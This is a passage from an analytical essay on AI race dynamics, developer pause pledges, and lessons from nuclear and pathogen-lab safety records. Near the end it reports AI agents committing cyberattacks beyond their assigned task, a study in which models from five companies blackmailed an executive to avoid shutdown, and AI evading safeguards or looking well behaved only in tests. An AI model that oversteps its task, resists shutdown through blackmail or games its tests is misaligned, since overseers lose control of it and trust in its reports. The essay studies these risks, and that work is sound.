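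The model assumes that any team can choose complete safety by going slowly enough, so a team without rivals would run no risk. If MIRI is right, no team today could choose a safety level much above 0.1, however much time it took. So the model shows how competition could make a safe technology dangerous, but it can't show that superintelligence would be safe to build without competition.

The teams in the model also have the same values and differ only in how capable they happen to be. They still take very different amounts of care because their leads and rivals differ. Real developers differ in their values too, and they may misjudge how safe their own systems are.

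### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

People who build a technology they think is dangerous often say in their defense that someone worse would otherwise build it. Amodei (2026) makes a form of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has tried to find a way between these extremes.

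Suppose, using invented figures, that a reckless developer is working alone on a system with a 40% risk of catastrophe. A careful developer then enters the field. Its own system would carry a 20% risk, and it has an even chance of finishing first. If nothing else changed, its entry would reduce the total risk to 30%. But each developer now hurries to beat the other, which adds 10 percentage points to the risk of both systems. The total is

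0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%.

The careful developer has spent a fortune and left everyone exactly as safe as before.

More generally, let b be the rival's risk when it works alone, a the careful developer's risk, w the chance that the careful developer wins, and d the amount the race adds to each. The risk after it enters is

w(a + d) + (1 − w)(b + d) = b − w(b − a) + d.

Entering reduces the risk only if d is less than w(b − a), and the two are equal in the example. A developer with a 10% chance of winning would do more harm than good if its entry added more than 2 points to the risk. So the argument is strongest for a developer that is much safer than its rivals, is likely to beat them, and doesn't make them hurry much. These conditions are hard to meet together, because a strong new competitor is the most likely to make its rivals hurry.

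The developer also has to estimate these numbers itself, and it has a strong incentive to favor itself. Two companies can each sincerely believe that the other is the reckless one. If they are equally safe, a equals b and any extra hurry increases the risk.

The calculation assumes that only the first system matters. If both developers eventually finish, and each system could independently cause a catastrophe, the careful developer's entry raises the risk to 52% even if nobody hurries (1 − 0.8 × 0.6). With the extra 10 points each from hurrying, the risk is 65%. Entering could still help if the first system, or its owner, stopped the second. But that would take a great deal of power, so it would again matter who holds it.

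Amodei's best reply is that a careful company can change its rivals for the better. He calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he says that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If the effect were strong enough, d would be negative, and the careful company would make its rivals' systems safer.

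thezvi answers that Anthropic is running two races at once. It encourages other companies to adopt its safety standards and also to hurry towards superintelligence. He considers those standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor bargain. He also notes that, as Amodei admits, a company can lead on safety from second place. If so, a careful company may not need to push the frontier forward to have a good influence, although it might find it harder to attract staff and money.

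### A pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

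A careful company can defend this change. Pausing alone is much like leaving the race, so the break-even condition applies in reverse. The other companies may hurry less, but the chance that a less careful one wins goes up. If Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, a solitary pause could increase the total risk. But the promise to pause now depends on having a lead, and a company is under the most pressure to cut corners when its rivals are close behind. In the model, a leading company with no margin over its rivals chooses no safety at all. Real companies are not that extreme, but even Anthropic, which has made caution central to its reputation, decided it could not promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

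Seven months later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports two reasons: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to work on alignment.

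Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. That step would help outsiders check whether a company was keeping its promises, but it would not slow any company down. The limits in the second step would slow companies down, but Amodei said that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

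Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and better protect AI models from theft. Keeping a lead in order to slow down fits the model, in which a leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. But by the same formula, the leader would take less care than before if the chip restrictions lengthened its lead by half and doubled the enmity.

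There were early signs of this problem. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei, but President Trump refused to slow down. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert thought that only people working in governance could efficiently defuse a race, especially an international one. If that is right, the companies' agreement will do little on its own.

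Elon Musk, who runs xAI, added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding a system would protect the public from people who might misuse it, but it would offer much less protection if the system escaped or somebody stole it during development.

### Whether racing helps the country that races

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in neither the world's interest nor any country's own. In their earlier payoffs, a country got 4 units of value if it raced alone and 3 if neither country raced. They now reduce the 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

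They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. This is strictly right, but on their figures racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races (1 unit instead of 0). A government would still have a reason to race if it could not influence its rival and was not sure what the rival would do.

The racers use this point in their reply. They say that if a rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger will exist whatever their own country does, so joining in adds only a little danger and greatly reduces the chance that the rival will dominate everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any country faces a rival that is certain to race no matter what, and they do not say what a country should do if it did. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, so it may create the competitor it feared. A country can also use agreements or threats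 to make its rival less likely to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's figures can be used to work out how much influence a country would need over its rival. Let q be the chance that the rival races if this country does, and p the chance that it races if this country holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2q on average, and holding back is worth 3 − 3p, so holding back is better if p is less than two-thirds of q. For example, if the rival is 90% likely to race when this country does, holding back would have to reduce that to below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their numbers should be taken only as a ranking of the outcomes, so the two-thirds threshold is an illustration. But it shows that their conclusion depends on how much one country's restraint affects the other.

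They also argue that the race had not really begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, talented people still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open-weight. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither public statements nor investment showed China to be racing for AGI. This became harder to believe after an American president announced that whoever wins AI wins. China's refusal to slow down does not prove that it is racing, but a nervous government in Washington might well think it does.

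War could add to the pressure on developers and armies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August 2026, considers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. An army short of time and people might use an AI system before anyone had tested it properly. In a long war, a weakened state without enough officials might also let AI take over intelligence work or decisions. The effect depends on how much speed or performance an army has to give up for safety. But commanders want weapons that behave predictably, which would make them more careful. The paper does not estimate the size of the effect.

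### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures may be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not stop her from falling. She may break a few bones if she falls from her current height, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

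Their argument about AI has four premises. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

1. A failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails, because they postpone the failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

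It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very hard to believe. They do not object to safety measures in general, since sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

The obvious objection is that failure is not certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would then have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it can. First, every safeguard relies on fallible people or devices. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the middle of a bullseye is much harder than hitting the dartboard, while doing damage doesn't require such precision. Third, if people use AI to provide the safety, its abilities to protect and to harm may be evenly matched, and then even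 a brief advantage for the harmful abilities would be enough for safety to fail.

These are good reasons to expect perfect safety to be very difficult, but they do not make failure certain. The argument can still hold if failure is uncertain. Suppose that a failure is certain without safety measures and would kill a million people, while a failure with them would kill 100 million. The measures would reduce expected deaths only if they brought the chance of failure below 1%. But if a failure at the present level of power would already kill everyone, postponing it could not make it much worse and would give people more years to live. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only up to the point where a failure could cause it.

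The third premise is easier to reject, because it assumes that AI keeps getting more powerful while safety measures postpone the failure. Chalk helps the climber keep climbing, but someone could also persuade her to stay at four feet until she has a rope. Similarly, a slowdown such as Greenblatt's Plan A holds back the power of AI while researchers work on safety, so it need not make the first failure any worse.

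The argument is more convincing against techniques that only help developers keep working at full speed. Nielsen, for example, complained that human feedback training helped to start a race. A measure that hides small failures without preventing large ones would be even worse. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents did far less harm than 10,000 deaths would, but they helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. If developers had only trained the agents to look well behaved during tests, he would have had less reason to worry until more powerful agents did something worse.

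## How far careful operators have reduced the risk from nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can hold forever, because each one relies on fallible people or devices. Two older technologies provide a good deal of evidence about how often safeguards fail in practice. States have held nuclear weapons since 1945, and laboratories have kept deadly pathogens for even longer. Their records are a test of premise 2, the claim that no available controller can close the route to catastrophe far enough.

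### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz counted seven nuclear states 35 years into the nuclear age, including India and Israel, and expected a new one to join occasionally. He thought "the gradual spread of nuclear weapons is more to be welcomed than feared" (quoted in Reason's *Learning to Love the Bomb*).

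Waltz starts from the fact that rulers want to survive. Before a conventional war, a ruler may gamble on winning, because defeat might mean losing only a province. Nobody can expect to gain much from attacking a state that might destroy several of the attacker's cities in return. Even a modest chance of retaliation is enough to deter most people, including rulers who are neither wise nor kind. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?* in The National Interest, Waltz thought a major war would be practically impossible in a world of many nuclear powers.

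Waltz therefore partly agrees with the strong claim. He thinks it matters little which state holds nuclear weapons, but only because the weapons make nearly every holder cautious.

In Waltz and Sagan, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Scott Sagan of Stanford University argues against Waltz that "more will be worse". His main point is that the organisations that look after a state's weapons, such as armies, air forces and laboratories, follow routines, protect their own interests and sometimes hide mistakes. Deterrence works safely only if nobody attacks a new nuclear state before its arsenal is ready, its weapons can survive a first strike, and nobody launches one by accident or without permission. Sagan thinks organisations will often fail to meet these conditions even when meeting them is plainly in the state's interest. He expects new nuclear states to do worse than the superpowers did,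 because they build their arsenals in secret and may have a hostile neighbour a few minutes' flight away.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a little hard on Waltz. If nuclear weapons had prevented several wars on the scale of the Second World War, a single accidental explosion would not show that the world was worse off for having them, though an all-out nuclear war probably would. Both men could also be right, because Waltz gives reasons to expect few deliberate attacks and Sagan gives reasons to expect accidents.

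### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Cimbala (2017) observes that pessimists about the spread of nuclear weapons base some of their stronger arguments on theories about organisations. Sagan took much of his theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Perrow classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators don't understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to think. A university is complex, but its staff can usually take a few days to fix a timetable problem. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine and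 spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

On Perrow's theory, good management helps less than one would hope. Each extra alarm or backup is another part that can fail or mislead somebody. Tight coupling also requires staff to follow instructions exactly, while complexity requires them to improvise, and no organisation can train people to do both all the time. Perrow concluded that societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but could keep many other risky technologies and try to improve them.

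Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to avoid Perrow's problem, including the American navy's aircraft carriers. Planes land on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and explosives, and many of the crew are barely out of school, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers attributed this to leaders who put safety first, several people checking the same thing, constant training, and a culture in which even a junior sailor can stop a landing. They called such places high-reliability organisations.

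Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear forces. He expected the reliability theory to do well, since the United States had spent heavily on safety and had never had an accidental nuclear war. But he found many dangerous errors. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an air base in California went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile, although the Soviet Union might have mistaken it for an attack. The crew at a missile site in Montana gave themselves the means to launch without outside approval. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

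The theories conflict less than this suggests. The Berkeley group never claimed that anyone could prevent every accident, and Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents happen, so a long run without disaster can't easily refute it. The more important difference is that a carrier's crew practises thousands of landings and learns from the bad ones, whereas nobody has had that much practice at getting through a nuclear crisis.

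### Near-misses under four governments

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. The air force then built a separate site for such exercises. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced more false alarms.

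On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm to his superiors. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing.

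On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw it rising off the coast of Norway, and it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. After several minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

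On 9 March 2022, India's air force accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile during what the government called routine maintenance. The missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan protested but didn't retaliate. India took two days to explain publicly what had happened, and later dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures.

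None of these governments wanted a nuclear war at the time, so the incidents are good evidence for premise 1. They happened in a democracy, a communist state, a new and unstable republic, and a developing country with a small arsenal, and the controller's politics did not prevent errors in any of them.

The last safeguard was different each time. In 1979 it was a second set of instruments, which a government can buy. In 1983 it was partly one man's judgement, and another officer might have passed the warning on. In 2022 it was the absence of a warhead, together with Pakistan's restraint, which India could not control.

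It is hard to say how close any of the incidents came to war. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and some analysts think Yeltsin's advisers never took the rocket very seriously. Nobody knows whether the chance of a serious false alarm starting a war is closer to 1%, in which case ten of them would carry a risk of nearly 10%, or to one in a million, in which case the risk from ten would still be tiny.

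### Locks, switches and storage

Weapon designers describe their task as "always/never", meaning that a bomb must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. These requirements conflict because a lock that stops a rogue colonel could also stop a loyal one if an attack has destroyed the only office that knows the code.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, after officials found some of them on allied airfields with very little protection. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. Such a lock makes theft and unauthorised use much less dangerous, whoever attempts them. But the American navy didn't put comparable controls on its submarine missiles until the 1990s, because it worried about losing contact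 with the submarines in a war.

Other measures reduced the chance of an accidental explosion. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it. Engineers later added switches that respond only to a unique signal, parts that fail safely in a fire, and explosives that don't go off when a plane crashes. In 1968 the United States also stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium.

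The decision to stop routine flights with nuclear bombs aboard probably reduced the risk as much as any safety device, because bombs in storage can't fall from planes. China went further and for decades kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles, so those warheads could not have been launched within minutes of a false alarm. The number of warheads worldwide has also fallen, from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Many of the most effective safety measures have been forms of partial restraint, in which a controller accepts a slower or smaller arsenal.

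Procedures can also decay. In August 2007, when the US Air Force had been handling nuclear weapons for sixty years, a crew loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake and flew them across the country. Nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half.

### Gusterson's objection to "safe hands"

Until Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998, its air force armed them with a key like a bicycle lock key. British officials seem to have relied on the good character of their officers. If Pakistan had done the same, Western governments would probably have taken it as proof that Pakistan wasn't fit to have nuclear weapons.

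The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson objects to this double standard. In *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (1991), he examined how Westerners talk about poorer countries that seek the same weapons. He developed the argument in a 1999 article, *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination*, which examines four reasons people often give for keeping the bomb from such countries: that they are too poor to afford it, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lack the technical skill to look after it, and that their governments are too immature or fanatical to be trusted.

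Gusterson replies that each reason also applies to the established nuclear powers. The United States has poor citizens who could use the money. Its rivalry with the Soviet Union was unstable, especially at first, and its air force has dropped, burned and lost hydrogen bombs. It is also the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. He thinks people overlook these facts because they have already divided the world into responsible Western adults and impulsive others. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarises later research that found a similar pattern in American dealings with India. The two governments described themselves as rational partners, yet India still appeared as a non-Western country that might prove irresponsible.

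This is a strong objection to judging controllers by reputation. It also affects the evidence. The American record looks bad partly because historians have been able to read so much of it, so a government that publishes nothing may look safer than it is.

The objection doesn't show that all holders are equally dangerous. India did have a missile accident, and a state in a civil war would have trouble guarding a warhead whatever its culture. A fair comparison would judge every state by the same criteria: whether its weapons are locked, whether its warheads and missiles are stored apart, and how many minutes its leader has to decide whether to launch. If no state met these criteria well enough, the floor claim would follow, and Ban's slogan about "right hands" would apply to the United States and Britain as much as to any other state.

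### How risky is a flu laboratory?

There has never been an accidental nuclear war, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases, but laboratory accidents happen often enough to count. In 2012 two groups of scientists published experiments that altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study human flu. Two years later the American government paused funding for such work, and a dispute followed about how dangerous it was.

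*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and roughly estimated the risk. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest, had reported four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a yearly risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% of causing a pandemic.

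They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of about 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, and they give the resulting death toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure appears to be a slip, because 24% of 7 billion people at 1% mortality is about 17 million deaths. Their average toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year also fits a minimum of around 20 million.

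Lipsitch and Inglesby said their estimate might be too high, because most such work takes place in better-equipped laboratories, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. It might also be too low, because their 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, and some countries have looser standards than the United States. A second set of records, from an American government institute, showed one infection for every 100 years of full-time work.

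The virologist Ron Fouchier led one of the two ferret experiments, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. In January 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he objected that an average across ordinary laboratories was a poor guide to the risk in his. His staff handle the virus through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, work in pairs with animals, and are vaccinated against the strain they study. Anyone who may have been exposed takes antiviral drugs and goes into quarantine. Fouchier estimated how much each precaution reduced the risk and multiplied the estimates together. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed nearly all of his estimates.

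| Step in the calculation | Fouchier's figure | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of infection | Under 1 in 70,000 per worker per year, since none of the recorded infections was viral | He left out bacterial infections but kept the years of bacterial work |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 times lower | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 65% lower | The starting rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
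| Antiviral drugs | 80% lower | The same problem, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
| An infected worker sheds less virus | 100 times less spread | Probably 5 to 8 times |
| Quarantine | 100 times less spread | No data support the number, and quarantine also requires detection |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times less spread | This undercuts the reason for doing the research |

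Fouchier calculated that, among the ten people with access to the laboratory, an infection that spread to others would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Daniel Rozell, who pointed out that this is more than twice the age of the universe. Fouchier's estimate of the risk is also more than 30 million times lower than the other estimate, although both started from the same American records.

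The most serious objection is that some accidents bypass the precautions. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent anthrax, Ebola or dangerous flu material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed that it was harmless or uncontaminated. Airtight cabinets in the secure laboratory can't protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that investigators could not find a direct cause for most laboratory infections, which weakens a calculation that assumes people will notice accidents.

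Fouchier (2015) replied to another critic in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, pointing out that the CDC incidents had not infected anyone. But he accepted that his factor of ten needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some strains, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus, although his laboratory had separate security for that.

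If we start from the 0.2% rate, grant Fouchier his factor of ten, and accept that an infected worker in his laboratory would be five to eight times less infectious, the laboratory's yearly risk of starting a pandemic is between about one in 800,000 and one in 40,000. This middle estimate is 50 to 80 times lower than the average his critics calculated and at least half a million times higher than his own estimate. With the critics' death tolls, it still implies an average of about 20 to more than 30,000 deaths a year from one laboratory. An operator can therefore probably reduce the risk far below the average, but the remaining risk could still be too high to accept.

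When a calculated risk is as small as once in 33 billion years, most of the real risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong. If there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation has missed something important and that the true risk is 0.01% a year, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times the calculated figure.

Fouchier also argued that nature causes a flu pandemic about every 30 years, so the research would be worthwhile if it helped people prepare. This is an argument about premise 4. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that this argument conflicts with his claim about ferrets. If the altered viruses would spread poorly among people, their mutations are a poor guide to which natural viruses to worry about.

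### Newer laboratory figures

Later estimates are much closer to the critics' range than to Fouchier's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident anywhere in American research of this type would cause a pandemic. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz's estimate that each laboratory has a 0.3% chance per year of an accidental release. Klotz calculated that the 14 laboratories then doing such work on bird flu had about a 2.5% chance of causing a pandemic within five years.

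The official record looks better. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, says that since 2003 work in these laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the public. In 2023 it received 215 reports of possible releases, and only one worker fell ill. Many reports describe trivial events. According to Virology Blog, for example, a high-security laboratory has to record a computer crash as an incident even though no virus can escape that way.

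But the record covers only what the programme regulates. In 2009 an American researcher died of plague after an accident with a weakened strain that the rules exempted. Laboratories elsewhere have infected the public. A smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England, in 1978 came from a university laboratory, and the SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 probably came from a laboratory, according to Virology Blog, though perhaps through a vaccine trial rather than an accident. Fouchier says nobody knows what happened that year. Most experts accept it as the nearest thing to a pandemic caused by research.

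Canada publishes unusually detailed figures on laboratory exposures. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) counted 1,058 people in exposure incidents between 2016 and 2024, of whom 36 became infected, in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*. Nobody could say how 11 of the 36 caught the infection. About 7% of those exposed in academic laboratories became infected, compared with 2% in hospitals. The difference may reflect the pathogens and tasks involved as much as how careful people were.

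Reported laboratory incidents in Canada have also increased. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) found 3.8 incidents per 100 licences, and *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) found nearly 6.8. Laboratories may have become more careless or started reporting incidents more honestly.

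Cohen and colleagues also estimated how much routine testing, a cheap precaution, could reduce the risk that an infected laboratory worker starts an outbreak. They simulated a laboratory of 20 workers in a community of 980 other people and infected one worker with a virus like the original strain of Covid-19. Without routine testing, the chance of an outbreak of at least 50 cases was 42%. Testing every worker once a week cut it to between 20% and 30%, depending on how accurate the tests were and how quickly people isolated. Testing five times a week with good tests cut it to 12%.

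Such testing is not standard practice. Researchers told Cohen and colleagues that managers may think it unnecessary, expensive or likely to produce troublesome false alarms. The simulation assumed no false alarms. Laboratories could therefore be considerably safer than they are, but an infection would still have a 12% chance of causing an outbreak.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria, however good the laboratory. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only left-handed amino acids to build proteins and only right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody can build one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade and a great deal of money.

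Some scientists had been working towards building a mirror cell. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had hoped to learn how cells work by making one. Mirror molecules could also make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and others changed their minds after talking to immunologists and ecologists. Immune systems detect many bacteria by the shape of their molecules and have to cut up proteins to mount a full response, and both steps might fail with a mirror organism. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. It might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water with little to stop it.

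*Confronting risks of mirror life* considers building a weakness into mirror bacteria, such as dependence on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but rejects this as insufficient because the safeguard could fail or somebody could remove it. This amounts to the floor claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Premise 4 is also unusually easy to satisfy here, because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without making a living mirror cell. In Bostrom's terms, mirror bacteria would be a Type-0 danger that somebody noticed in time.

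The claim is still uncertain. A mirror bacterium might starve, because much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. The scientists reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that engineers could enable the bacterium to digest ordinary sugar. Researchers can test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, but a complete test would require the organism itself. MIRI raises the same problem about superintelligence.

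At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers broadly agreed that nobody should create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium. The researchers disagreed about how early to stop. Some want to restrict work on a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Others, such as the chemist Ting Zhu, whose group makes mirror-image enzymes, have defended research on mirror molecules as useful and still very far from producing a living cell. The people best placed to build mirror bacteria gave up the idea before any company or army had invested much in it, which supports Winner's view that societies have the most choice about a technology at the start.

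### What survival so far can prove

The roughly eighty years without a nuclear war between states are weaker evidence that the weapons are in good enough hands than people often think. Arguing against Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby used the standard rule that if something has never happened in n years, the data are compatible with a yearly rate of up to about 3/n. Eighty years without a nuclear war therefore can't rule out a yearly risk of nearly 4%, which would mean about an 85% chance of war over the next fifty years.

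The evidence is weaker still for an event that would kill everyone, because only survivors can examine the record. Imagine a hundred planets with a 2% yearly risk of extinction and a hundred with a 0.1% risk. After eighty years, about 20 of the first group and 92 of the second would still have inhabitants. All 112 would have a record free of extinction, so people who reasoned only from that record would judge the 2% planets as safe as the 0.1% planets.

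Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. Some say that a person who learns she lives on one of the 112 planets could reasonably bet that it is a safer one, since most are. Others reply that she could never have observed anything except survival, so her survival is not evidence of safety. The effect is much weaker for nuclear war than for extinction, because many people would probably survive a nuclear war and know that it had happened. The absence of one is therefore evidence about the risk, although the 4% limit still applies.

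Near-misses and small accidents are more informative because people survive to record them. They show how often the first safeguards fail, and sometimes how many others remained. Researchers can begin to estimate the risk of a pandemic from four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, but could not do so from the absence of pandemics alone.

### Where AI differs

Nuclear safety engineers have to plan for fires, crashes, careless crews and thieves, but the warhead itself stays as they left it. A virus can evolve, but it doesn't plan how to escape containment. If a misaligned AI system could recognise its safeguards and look for ways round them, the failures of those safeguards would no longer be independent. A second safeguard multiplies the protection only if whatever defeats the first doesn't also defeat the second.

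AI is also harder to contain without losing its benefits. States get most of what they want from nuclear weapons without ever using them, and scientists can study a virus inside a sealed cabinet. But a company earns money from an AI model by connecting it to millions of people and other computer systems. Isolating the model would make it safer but remove most of its value, so commercial pressure works against the kind of restraint that helped most with nuclear weapons.

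In other respects AI should be easier to make safe. Developers can run the same system through a test a million times, which nobody can do with a nuclear crisis, and they can correct every copy of a model they host within hours. They could also study small failures in detail, as aircraft carrier crews do. Whether this helps with superintelligence depends on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, which MIRI and its critics disagree about.

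## Whether AI developers differ in the risk they run

Developers can learn from small failures only if somebody records them. In 2026, AI companies and outside testers published many such records, so we can begin to check whether the same failures appear regardless of who builds the system. If they do, finding a better developer may not help much. But premise 2 is harder to defend if one developer has largely avoided these failures, because that developer may have found a way to reduce the risk.

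### Giving different companies' models the same test

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that tested 16 models from several companies in the same fictional scenarios. In one, the model managed a firm's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of trials. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, though a few other models did so much less often.

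Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options and said it knew of no such case in real use, so these percentages are a poor guide to everyday behaviour. But models from five rival companies had the same weakness, and Anthropic's model did no better, despite the company's reputation for caution.

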